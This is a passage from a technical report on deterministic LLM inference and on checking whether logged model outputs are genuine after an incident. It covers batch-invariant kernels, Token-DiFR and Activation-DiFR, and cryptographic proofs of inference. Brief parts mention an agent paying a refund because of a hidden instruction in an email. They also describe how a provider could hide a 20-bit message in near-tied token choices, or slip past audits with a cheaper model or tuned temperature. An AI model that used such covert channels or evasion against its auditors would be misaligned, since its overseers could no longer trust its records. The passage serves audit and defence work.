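Under the first rule, token 251 moves from the second part to the first when the text grows from 1,000 to 1,024 tokens, so the subtotals can round differently. Under the second rule, each of the first 1,000 tokens stays in the same part. The 24 later tokens don't affect the result for token 1,000, because a token's attention covers only that token and the ones before it.

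SGLang also has to align its prompt chunks with these boundaries. LMSYS gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass and parts of 2,048 tokens. After the first prompt, the pass has room for 2,192 tokens of the second. The normal scheduler would use all of that room and stop 144 tokens into the second part, while the deterministic scheduler stops at 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt for the next pass.

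### Sampling with a fixed seed

For sampling, a server also needs repeatable random numbers. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the request's seed to compute a pseudo-random number $g_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

If the $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same logits and seed always give the same token.

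The mode does not always make seeded outputs repeatable. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *DETENT* that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. The outputs were repeatable when every request used ordinary temperature sampling, but a public service can't rely on that because its users choose different settings.

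### Extra time or lost throughput?

Batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 answers in the Feynman test identical. The slowdown they cause is easy to misread because some reports give the extra running time and others give the drop in throughput, the number of tokens processed per second. If a job takes a fraction $t$ longer, throughput falls by $t/(1+t)$, so a job that takes 100% longer loses 50% of its throughput.

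Thinking Machines timed Qwen3-8B generating 1,000 short answers. This took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to its attention kernel. LMSYS describes the last result as a 61.5% slowdown, meaning it took 61.5% more time than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's own headline figure for SGLang, 34.35%, is also the extra time, averaged over three text lengths and two sets of attention kernels. The table converts these and two later measurements to both scales.

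| Measurement | Extra running time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, first version | 112% | 53% |
| Thinking Machines, improved attention | 62% | 38% |
| LMSYS, SGLang average | 34% | 26% |
| *LLM-42*'s test of SGLang's mode | 32–56% | 24–36% |
| *CoRun*'s test of vLLM's mode, worst case | 285% | 74% |

Thinking Machines also reports a throughput loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone. *LLM-42* reports a much larger loss for the company's kernel on a different GPU and matrix shape, where it peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's library reached 527.

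The rows don't show which mode is fastest, because the models, workloads and GPUs differ. Their figures also go out of date quickly. Xin and colleagues found that deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a 2026 version of SGLang as in the older version used in *LLM-42*.

The slowdown affects everyone on the server, including users who don't need repeatable answers. In one test in *LLM-42*, a server generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second. In 2025, LMSYS recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

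### A formal definition of deterministic inference

Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server, so a batch-invariant kernel alone doesn't make the system deterministic. In September 2026, Qin and colleagues published a definition of determinism for the whole system, along with Vosti, a serving program they built to satisfy it.

If the same prompt arrives twice at servers with the same configuration, and the token sampler starts in the same state both times, the logits must be identical in every bit and the tokens must be the same at every position that both runs reach. Other users' requests, the contents of the cache and the server's scheduling must make no difference.

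In symbols, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the prompts of the two requests and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the initial sampler states. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two output records, each a list of pairs $(\ell, y)$ giving the logits and the chosen token at each position. The system is deterministic if, for every pair of runs under a fixed configuration,

$$(p_1 = p_2 \;\wedge\; s_1 = s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; (V_1 \preceq V_2 \;\vee\; V_2 \preceq V_1)$$

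where $A \preceq B$ means that $A$ is identical to the beginning of $B$. The condition has this form because one run may have got further than the other. If the first has produced 40 tokens and the second 100, the 40 must match the first 40 of the 100.

The configuration includes the weights, the number formats and any part of the hardware and software that affects the values. The definition therefore allows outputs to change when a provider moves to a different GPU. It also doesn't require correct answers. Qin and colleagues point out that a server would be perfectly deterministic if it returned zero for every logit and the same token every time.

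### Why the production modes passed on Llama and failed on Gemma

Qin and colleagues then tested the existing modes against this standard on an H200 GPU. They changed the batch, split prompts into different chunks, processed the same tokens by prefill instead of decode, and reused cached prefixes instead of recomputing them. After each change, they checked whether the logits stayed identical in every bit. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's modes with two sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and a set written in Triton, a language for GPU programs.

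On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton kernels, passed every batch and chunk test but matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category:

| Gemma 3 4B | Different batch | Different chunks | Prefill against decode | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
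| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of these mismatches to Gemma's sliding-window attention, in which certain layers use only the most recent tokens. With FlashAttention 3, both programs use a single text-length limit for the whole batch to decide whether it needs the window, so one user's long text can change which kernel processes another user's short text. Separately, vLLM's Triton kernels sometimes process a block of tokens that all lie outside the window. This should have no effect, but it can reset a stored maximum and change how later numbers round.

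These mismatches are in the logits and may not change the text. Qin and colleagues describe them as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. According to Chugh, vLLM's developers have validated their mode on several model families, including Llama and Qwen3, but their list does not include Gemma. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains that an operator can switch the mode on with a single setting, and the tests show that it will run on Gemma without making the logits batch-invariant. A company that wants repeatable outputs should test the mode on its own model.

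Forced replay can use prefill for an answer that the server originally decoded, so it matters whether prefill and decode give the same logits. On Llama, they did in vLLM's mode, so forced replay on the same configuration should recover the original scores exactly. SGLang's Triton version would leave small differences in almost every score, even though it passed all the batch tests.

### What Vosti proves and what it takes on trust

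Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, so Qin and colleagues also wrote a mathematical proof that Vosti meets the definition and had a computer check it. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, for 14,000 lines of code.

The part of the proof on scheduling and the cache shows that every cache entry is identical to the one Vosti would get by processing the same text from the beginning with an empty cache. This is true when the server starts, because the cache is empty, and every later step preserves it. An entry is therefore the same whether it comes from an earlier request or Vosti discarded it and computed it again. Before reusing an entry, Vosti compares the actual tokens rather than relying on a hash, since two different texts could have the same hash.

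In the other part, an automatic checker proves from each kernel's code that the kernel performs the same operations on a token, in the same order, whether the token is alone or in a batch. For attention, it must also prove that blocks outside the visible text leave the running result unchanged, a property that vLLM's Triton kernels lack.

The proof assumes that the compiler translates the kernels faithfully and that the GPU works correctly, so a faulty chip could still change an output. It also relies on an unchecked translation between the two parts and assumes that no infinite or invalid number occurs in attention. Vosti doesn't check for these numbers as it runs. Qin and colleagues support these assumptions with 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, and every comparison matched bit for bit.

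Vosti currently runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest systems. It generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower at processing prompts. In a simulated agent workload, it was slower overall than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### Checking tokens after generating them

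Most fast kernels have a weaker property that is still useful: as long as the shape of the batch stays the same, a request gets the same result in any position. *CoRun* calls this position invariance. If $F_n$ is a kernel for a batch $X$ of $n$ requests, then for any reordering $P$,

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

Reordering the requests in a batch changes the order of the results but not their values. A server can therefore keep its fast kernels and get repeatable results by controlling the shape of the batch.

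*LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, fixes the shape of the computation only when checking tokens. The server first generates tokens in the normal way, then processes a group of them again in a checking pass and releases only the tokens that this pass confirms. Suppose the server has confirmed one token and then generated three more. The checking pass takes all four and computes which token should follow each of them. If the results match the first new token but not the second, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the checking pass, discards the third and continues generating from there.

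The server also replaces the cache entries for these tokens with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, rounding differences from the normal pass could affect later tokens even if the text so far was correct. Each check confirms at least one token, so generation always progresses.

Larger checks use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work when they find a mismatch. With checks of 32 tokens, the server generated about 7% extra tokens, compared with 46% for checks of 256. *LLM-42* therefore combines small groups of tokens from several requests in one check.

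Only requests that ask for a deterministic answer need checking. In the test with 11 requests, the server generated 911 tokens per second when one request asked for a deterministic answer, close to the normal 931. The method is much less attractive when every request asks for one. Xin and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of SGLang and found that, in that case, its median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times that of their own system, Detent.

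### Keeping the batch the same shape

*CoRun*, from Nanjing University and Tencent, controls the shape from the start by processing each prompt alone, then filling the decode batch with dummy tokens up to a fixed size, such as 256. Each request also has its own random-number generator, so its draws don't change if it moves to another place in the batch.

In one example with 32 requests, a decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with *CoRun*. The method works well for large jobs that keep the batch full, but it wastes computation on a quiet server because the GPU also processes the dummy tokens. With a single active request, *CoRun* was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the fixed size exceeded 64.

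The main evidence for the method's repeatability is a proof that relies on position invariance. The accompanying test covered only 32 prompts per model and up to eight tokens per answer. Answers that short would not reveal most changes in text, but the test also required the tokens' probabilities to match exactly, which is a much more sensitive check.

BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, protects chosen requests without processing their prompts separately. Its main version puts each prompt in a batch in its own row and pads all the rows to the same width. A batch of four prompts in rows of 192 tokens therefore always has the same shape, even if the three prompts alongside the protected one change in length. The protected request stays in the same row and goes through the same additions.

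This method needs no new kernels, but it works only with kernels that repeat their results when the shape is the same, so Qi and colleagues switched off the cuDNN attention kernels that had varied in their tests. The guarantee holds only within a single batch size, so a request that ran in a batch of four may give a different answer in a batch of eight.

### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent (Xin and colleagues) allows the batch to change size and keeps most of the speed of ordinary kernels. It works because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once the server has selected how to run them. The batch affects the result by influencing that selection.

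Detent represents the choice of kernels as a network of intermediate values connecting the batch to the chosen kernels. It looks for the smallest set of values that, when fixed, blocks every path from the batch to the kernels. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the network has 8,076 values, and fixing three of them is enough. Detent then tests different settings for those values and keeps the fastest for the expected traffic.

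Xin and colleagues measured the effect on 1,319 school-level maths problems, using greedy decoding at three levels of traffic. With SGLang's standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed with the traffic on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33. Detent produced the same text at both higher levels. At the lowest level, it used different fixed values, so some of the text could differ.

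Detent's speed depends on choosing suitable values. When Xin and colleagues ran a workload of long documents with values meant for short chats, responses took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right ones. Someone also has to describe the selection process for each type of kernel in Detent's own language and supply kernels that are already batch-invariant. Unlike Vosti, Detent works on several GPUs and with mixture-of-experts models.

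The table compares the methods' costs. All of them also require the same model, GPU type, number of GPUs and software.

| Method | What else has to stay the same | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes | The mode's settings | 1.67–10.3 times standard latency per token, according to Xin and colleagues |
| *LLM-42* | Shape of the checking pass | About 2% of throughput with one deterministic request in 11 |
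| *CoRun* | Padded batch size | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| BlockLock | Batch size and row width | 0.5–0.8% more latency than standard PyTorch batching |
| Detent | The fixed values | 1.04–1.17 times standard latency per token |

Detent's figure is more informative for a commercial service than BlockLock's, because Xin and colleagues compared Detent with vLLM and SGLang at their normal settings. BlockLock's figure looks the best, but its baseline is batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, rather than an optimised serving program.

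### Repeating a result on a different GPU

None of these methods makes an A100 and an H100 produce the same results. Two other methods are designed to, one by making the differences very small and the other by removing them.

LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, stores most weights in BF16 but does all calculations in FP32. Different GPUs may still add the numbers in different orders, but FP32 rounding errors are so small that they rarely change a token. Cooper and colleagues report that the outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

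LayerCast is slow because it makes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix every time it uses that matrix. The GPU then reads twice as many bytes, and reading weights from memory limits the speed of decode. Cooper and colleagues' alternative, ReproFuse, converts the weights inside the kernel, so the GPU reads them in BF16.

ReproFuse also fixes the order of addition. The kernel splits each sum based only on the dimensions of the matrices, not on the number of processors or on timings of different options, and it combines the parts in a fixed sequence. It uses the ordinary FP32 units, which follow a common standard, instead of the special matrix circuits, which round differently on different generations of GPU. Cooper and colleagues tested seven multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. All seven gave identical bits on the three GPUs with ReproFuse, and none did with LayerCast.

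ReproFuse ran whole models 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Both methods use FP32 and avoid the matrix circuits, which probably makes them much slower than ordinary BF16 when the batch is large. ReproFuse's guarantee covers only the matrix multiplications by the model's weights. Attention and normalisation still use the serving program's FP32 kernels, which could differ between GPUs.

Changing the number of GPUs is a separate problem, because the GPUs may split a sum between them. *CoRun* cites a method called tree-based invariant kernels, which arranges the additions within and between GPUs into one fixed tree, so that two GPUs can give the same result as four.

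### Why developers want this for training

Reinforcement learning gives developers a reason besides incidents to accept the drawbacks of repeatable inference. During this training, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A fast serving program usually generates the answers, and a separate training program then recomputes the probability of each token.

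The serving program and the trainer should compute the same probabilities if they have the same weights, but they round differently, and with a mixture-of-experts model they may even use different experts. If the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer computes 0.52, the trainer is learning from an answer from a slightly different model than the one it is adjusting. Researchers call this off-policy training. They can correct for it by scaling each token's contribution to the update by a factor based on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.52/0.50 = 1.04, or they can make the two programs agree exactly.

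Thinking Machines tried both in an experiment with maths problems. Chugh recounts that without the correction, the model's reward collapsed around step 318. With the correction, training was stable and the KL divergence between the two programs stayed near 0.001, apart from occasional spikes. With identical arithmetic, the divergence was exactly zero throughout and no correction was needed. The experiment therefore shows that exact agreement works, but not that it is the only solution.

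Xin and colleagues report a similar collapse on a small reasoning model. With standard settings, the model's reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and its score on AIME'24 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When the trainer and the server both used Detent's kernels and fixed values, the reward rose to 0.843, but each token took 18% longer. The training recipe was already known to collapse in BF16, so the result shows how much harm the mismatch can do but not how common that harm is.

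LMSYS went further and made the whole training process repeatable. Two separate runs on Qwen3-8B gave identical training curves. LMSYS had to change the trainer as well, including using an attention kernel whose backward pass gives the same result each time. If training caused an incident, a developer with this setup could repeat the run and find when the behaviour first appeared.

DeepSeek-V4's training software uses batch-invariant kernels throughout, according to Qin and colleagues. *CoRun* gives DeepSeek's reasons as debugging, the study of training stability and reproducible post-training. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels for decode, one for when the GPU is full and one that spreads a single text over several processors when it is not. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing any bits of the result. DeepSeek's use of batch-invariant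 kernels is evidence that a large developer finds the trade-off acceptable in training, but it doesn't mean that answers from DeepSeek's public service are repeatable.

### Turning on a repeatable mode after an incident

If an ordinary server produced a harmful output, an investigator can't recover it by switching to a repeatable mode afterwards. The re-runs will agree with one another, but not necessarily with the original. In the Feynman test, even if the batch-invariant server's single answer was the ordinary server's most common one, it would match only 7.8% of the ordinary server's runs.

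This could lead an investigator to mistake a thousand identical re-runs that contradict the log for strong evidence that somebody altered it. The re-runs amount to a single observation, made under conditions that differ from the original. LayerCast and ReproFuse also can't be expected to reproduce an output from a normal BF16 server, because they change the precision of the arithmetic.

An investigator can repeat the original calculation only if the server was already running in a repeatable mode or if its state was recorded, including the batch sizes that Cankaya proposes logging. Such a record may not be enough if the kernels use atomic additions.

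With a repeatable mode, investigators need fewer records, but they still need the seed, the tool results and the exact model, software and hardware configuration. With Detent they also need the fixed values, and with BlockLock the batch size and row width. Even so, the result may depend on something the mode was supposed to remove. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, for example, results on one of Ronan's four GPU types still varied with the state of the compile cache.

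*LLM-42* and BlockLock save money by making the output deterministic for only some requests, but nobody knows in advance which request will cause an incident. If users have to ask for determinism, most of the outputs that later need investigating will probably have been generated without it. A company could instead choose requests based on what the model can do, and require determinism for every request from an agent that can make payments or delete files.

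## Checking a recorded output when exact replay fails

When an output came from an ordinary server, an investigator usually can't require an exact match, because re-runs with the same model and settings also differ slightly. The investigator instead has to judge whether a particular model and settings produced the logged output. The check must tolerate enough variation to accept genuine logs while still rejecting forgeries.

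Researchers mostly study how to check outputs because customers can't see what they are paying for. A provider can save money by running a smaller model or by storing the weights in fewer bits (quantisation). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. The same checks can help test a log after an incident.

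### Checks that assume exact repetition

The simplest check is to regenerate part of the output and compare the tokens. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a method in which several validators each regenerate a few randomly chosen segments of an answer. A validator gives the model the prompt and the recorded text up to the start of a segment, then lets it continue. In the paper's test, a 792-token answer took 32.1 seconds to generate, and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds.

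If someone has altered $f$ of the $k$ segments, and each of $q$ validators checks $r$ of them, the chance that at least one validator checks an altered segment is

$$1-\left(\frac{\binom{k-f}{r}}{\binom{k}{r}}\right)^{q}$$

With two of 20 segments altered and ten validators, this is 65% if each checks one segment and 88% if each checks two.

The method treats any mismatch as tampering, so it needs the arithmetic to repeat exactly. When Chong and colleagues generated an answer on one GPU model and checked it on another, the untampered answer failed verification. Using the same GPU model may not be enough, because the validator prefills text that the original server decoded. Chong and colleagues assumed that results would match on identical hardware but did not measure this.

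A verifier can sometimes do an exact check without the original type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on a 4,000-token text, it correctly predicted every bit of 71 million intermediate values from attention. The program is slow, but a verifier can check a random sample of a provider's records. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The provider still has to record its batch sizes and avoid atomic additions, and the program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models.

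### How Token-DiFR works

Token-DiFR, which Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DiFR*, tolerates small numerical differences. It combines forced replay with the original random seed:

1. The provider generates an answer using a known seed and records the tokens.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position.
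3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers and works out which token the trusted copy would have chosen at each position.
4. Each recorded token gets a score for how far it falls behind that choice.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

Like SGLang's deterministic mode, vLLM adds a random number to each logit and picks the highest total. If $z_i$ is a token's logit, $g_i$ its random number and $T$ the temperature, the score of the recorded token $t$ is

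$$s_t=\max_i\left(z_i+T g_i\right)-\left(z_t+T g_t\right)$$

The score is zero if the trusted copy chooses the same token. The verifier caps high scores so that a few outliers don't dominate the average.

The refund agent from earlier sections shows why the seed matters. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers in this table:

| Next step | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the log contains this step |
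|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.1 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 2.9 |

The model escalates 20% of the time, so a log showing an escalation would look normal to someone without the seed. But the seed is consistent only with the lookup, unless numerical differences shifted the totals by at least 0.35, so the provider can no longer attribute an unusual choice to chance.

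The seed also helps expose a forged answer from the same model, which ordinary forced replay can't detect. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, answers generated with the wrong seed still matched the trusted copy's choices on 76% to 85% of tokens, because many tokens are almost certain regardless of the random numbers. But honest answers usually matched on 97% or more, so the difference was obvious within a few hundred tokens.

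The seed has to be fixed before the provider sees the output. The model denies the refund 1.9% of the time, so a provider that wanted a denial could otherwise find a seed that produces one after about 50 tries. Finding a seed that produces a long answer with specific wording would take far too many tries. A customer can prevent this kind of search by choosing the seed and sending it with the request, if the service allows this.

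### How well it detects deviations

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts with the correct configuration on different GPUs, then changed one setting at a time. They measured detection by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen batch generated with the correct configuration. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

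The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. The last two columns use a stricter version of the AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Change | AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 300 tokens | Strict AUC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Key-value cache stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
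| Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's main result, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is therefore less impressive when false alarms must be rare. By that standard, the small temperature change was undetectable even with 10,000 tokens, but it became detectable when the verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider.

The tests of Token-DiFR also included a simulated software bug that made the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose at random from either the two or the 32 most likely tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score missed the two-candidate version because the few bad tokens were hard to distinguish from the differences that occur in correct runs. Counting only the most extreme 0.01% of scores gave perfect detection with 10,000 tokens. This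 suggests a provider could have used such a check to find Anthropic's 2025 token-selection fault, which sometimes removed the most likely token.

All these figures are for batches of tokens, and a single token is much weaker evidence. When an A100 generated Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers and an H200 checked them, about one honest token in 1,000 scored above 4. A denial with a score of 2.9 would be suspicious in that setting, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had altered the log. Llama 3.1 8B was much less noisy, with only about one honest token in 10,000 scoring above 1.8.

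### Fingerprints of internal activity

When two models choose the same token, the text doesn't show whether their logits matched. Even models with 4-bit weights matched the trusted copy on about 92% of tokens, so Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens to detect the quantization. Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares the models' internal activations instead.

At a given token, the model's internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, $a$. The provider multiplies it by a random matrix $P$ to produce a much shorter list, the fingerprint $Pa$, and stores it with the output. The verifier replays the text, obtains its own internal state $\hat a$, and computes the distance

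$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the two states usually remains visible after compression. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprints often need less than one byte per token, though detecting an 8-bit cache across different GPU types took 7.25 bytes.

Activation-DiFR works without the seed, but it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and store valid fingerprints. The provider also has to produce the fingerprints when it serves the request, so an investigator can't add them after an incident.

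### How much difference to tolerate

The threshold depends on which differences count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by pooling runs from different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs. They excluded runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B in another program, Hugging Face's Transformers library, from their main honest baseline. Those runs differed from the reference about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache did, so including them might have allowed a provider with an 8-bit cache to pass.

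A high score can also have an innocent explanation. Karvonen and colleagues checked about 500,000 tokens from each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Three diverged noticeably from the reference, but two used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit models as malicious when the trusted copy ran at full precision. The verifier should therefore use the configuration the provider declared and treat a high score as evidence that the outputs differ, not that the provider was dishonest.

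If forgery is rare, most of the logs a check flags may be genuine, even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one log in 1,000 is forged, and a check catches every forged log but also flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag about 11 logs in every 1,000, and ten of them will be genuine.

Instead of measuring honest runs, a verifier can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the error is at most about

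$$(n-1)\,u\sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding step, about 0.00000006 in FP32. For 4,096 numbers whose absolute values add up to 1,000, the limit is about 0.24. Real errors are usually far smaller because many of them cancel, so this limit leaves room for tampering.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared worst-case error limits with measured ones. To set the measured limits, they recorded how much each operation's results differed across four GPU types, then tripled those differences as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits. The team then tried to change Qwen3-8B's next token by altering its intermediate results while staying within the limits. They succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under the worst-case limits and in none under the measured ones. The measured limits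 caused no false alarms on 1,000 inputs whose results had not been altered.

These tests used FP32, and the result may not carry over to models that run in BF16. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that harmful changes in BF16 can be about as small as ordinary rounding differences, so almost no threshold separates the two without many false alarms. It recommends FP32 as the minimum for verification. There is also no general guarantee that small errors stay small. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a construction by Zamir in which tiny deviations in each layer together control a network's final output.

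Any tolerance leaves some freedom to cheat. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), another verification scheme, explicitly treats deviations within its error budget as noise. With Token-DiFR, a provider can choose either token when two totals are nearly tied. If that happens at 20 points in an answer, the provider can hide a 20-bit message, one bit per choice. Cankaya argues that statistical checks can limit such messages but can't eliminate them, whereas exact recomputation can eliminate them.

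A single choice between nearly tied tokens may be enough to change what an agent does. If looking up an order and escalating the case are almost tied, someone could deliberately select the escalation. Forced replay would then show one small score, followed by text that fits perfectly, because the model generated the rest normally from the chosen token. A flip caused by rounding would leave the same trace.

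### When the seed is missing

Many logs contain no usable seed. The verifier doesn't need one under greedy decoding, so a customer can audit a service by sending requests at temperature zero, which makes decoding greedy. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. The audit also can't show what the service did during an earlier incident, because it tests the service as it is now.

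If the provider sampled the answer, the verifier can still measure how probable each recorded token was. Cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it needs roughly five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as quantisation. It is also easy to evade. The original model normally assigns slightly lower probabilities to a 4-bit model's text than to its own, but lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89 made the two averages match. Detection by cross-entropy then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

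Another approach is to compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. One such test needs about 100 reference answers for each prompt. Comparing answers this way can show that a service is running the wrong model, but it provides little evidence about whether one logged answer is genuine.

A seed alone may not be enough, because the verifier also needs to know how the provider turns it into random numbers. If the provider used speculative decoding, the server may also have to record whether each token was an accepted guess or a replacement.

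### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, a verifier can check that an output follows from a particular model and prompt without running the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then produces a proof that is quick to check and practically impossible to create for an incorrect calculation.

Proving a whole answer is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove each pass through a 13-billion-weight model, or about 18 days for 2,000 tokens. Some newer methods therefore check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) follows one random path through the network, checking one neuron in each layer.

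Lim and Yong split the calculation into chunks. The provider first commits to all the numbers that pass between chunks, and a random draw then decides which chunks it must prove. If the provider knew the selection in advance, it could calculate only those chunks honestly. The draw must come from outside the provider's control, because otherwise the provider could keep changing its commitments until the selection missed a false chunk. Each such attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

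In Lim and Yong's largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the provider proved the two chunks connected to the prompt and the answer, plus three drawn from the other 161. A single false chunk among those 161 would have had a 1.9% chance of being checked. Committing and proving took 21 minutes and verification took 46 seconds, but running the model in the required form took 13.5 hours. Both work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol commercially.

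The long running time comes from converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which suits the proof system. Lim and Yong call the converted model the canonical model, and it doesn't always behave like the original. For the small model TinyLlama, the two versions ranked the same next token highest at about 85% of 334,705 positions. When both continued 16 short prompts by eight tokens, only 31% of the continuations matched completely. Even the canonical model wasn't repeatable on a GPU, where four of 20 runs produced different tokens.

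A provider could serve answers from the ordinary model and later prove a replay on the canonical one. Lim and Yong warn that such a proof is "not evidence that an earlier native floating-point execution took place". Suppose the refund agent paid a customer, and the provider then proves that the canonical model refuses the same request. Even if the proof is valid, it doesn't show that the original agent refused. It would settle the dispute only if the customer's answer had come from the proved calculation and the proof covered every chunk.

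### What the checks can settle after an incident

Suppose the refund agent wrote several thousand tokens of reasoning before paying, and the log includes the seed. Token-DiFR would probably detect if the provider had secretly switched to a smaller model or 4-bit weights, or if someone had replaced the reasoning with another sample from the same model. An edit that changed a payment from $100 to $1,000 would be harder to establish, because it might affect only one or two tokens. The investigator should look at the scores of those tokens instead of the average, and compare the amount with the bank's record.

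A complete and genuine log would pass every check even if the agent paid because of a hidden instruction in an email. The investigator would still need to use resampling to test whether the instruction influenced the payment.

The checks could help if somebody had deleted the instruction from the log. The trusted copy would then receive an ordinary email and might assign a much higher probability to refusing the refund than to paying it, so the recorded payment would get a high score. That score would give the investigator a reason to look for the original email, though it wouldn't show what was missing.

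Only the provider, or someone else with access to the weights, can run Token-DiFR or Activation-DiFR on a closed model. If the provider runs the check, outsiders have to trust that it used the same model that served the original request.

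## What has to be recorded, and what the law requires

To replay an output or check a log, an investigator needs data that somebody saved before anyone knew there would be an incident. Most of this data is cheap to store, but much of it exists only on the provider's servers, and AI laws rarely specify which parts a company must keep.

### A record for one request

Suppose the refund agent sends a model 8,000 tokens of instructions, conversation and tool results, and the model generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning that end in a command to pay. The table lists the parts of a full record of that request, with an estimated size for each.

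| What to record | Size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens, as vocabulary numbers | 40 kB | All four kinds of replay |
| Tool calls and raw results, with times | 10 kB | Recorded-output replay, and continuing from a chosen step |
| Seed, sampler settings, hashes of the weights and templates, software and kernel versions, GPU type and number | 2 kB | Any replay that runs the model again, and seeded checks such as Token-DiFR |
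| Batch size at each forward pass, and where the server split the prompt | 8 kB | Exact re-runs on an ordinary server |
| Origin of each reused cache block | 8 kB | Exact re-runs on an ordinary server |
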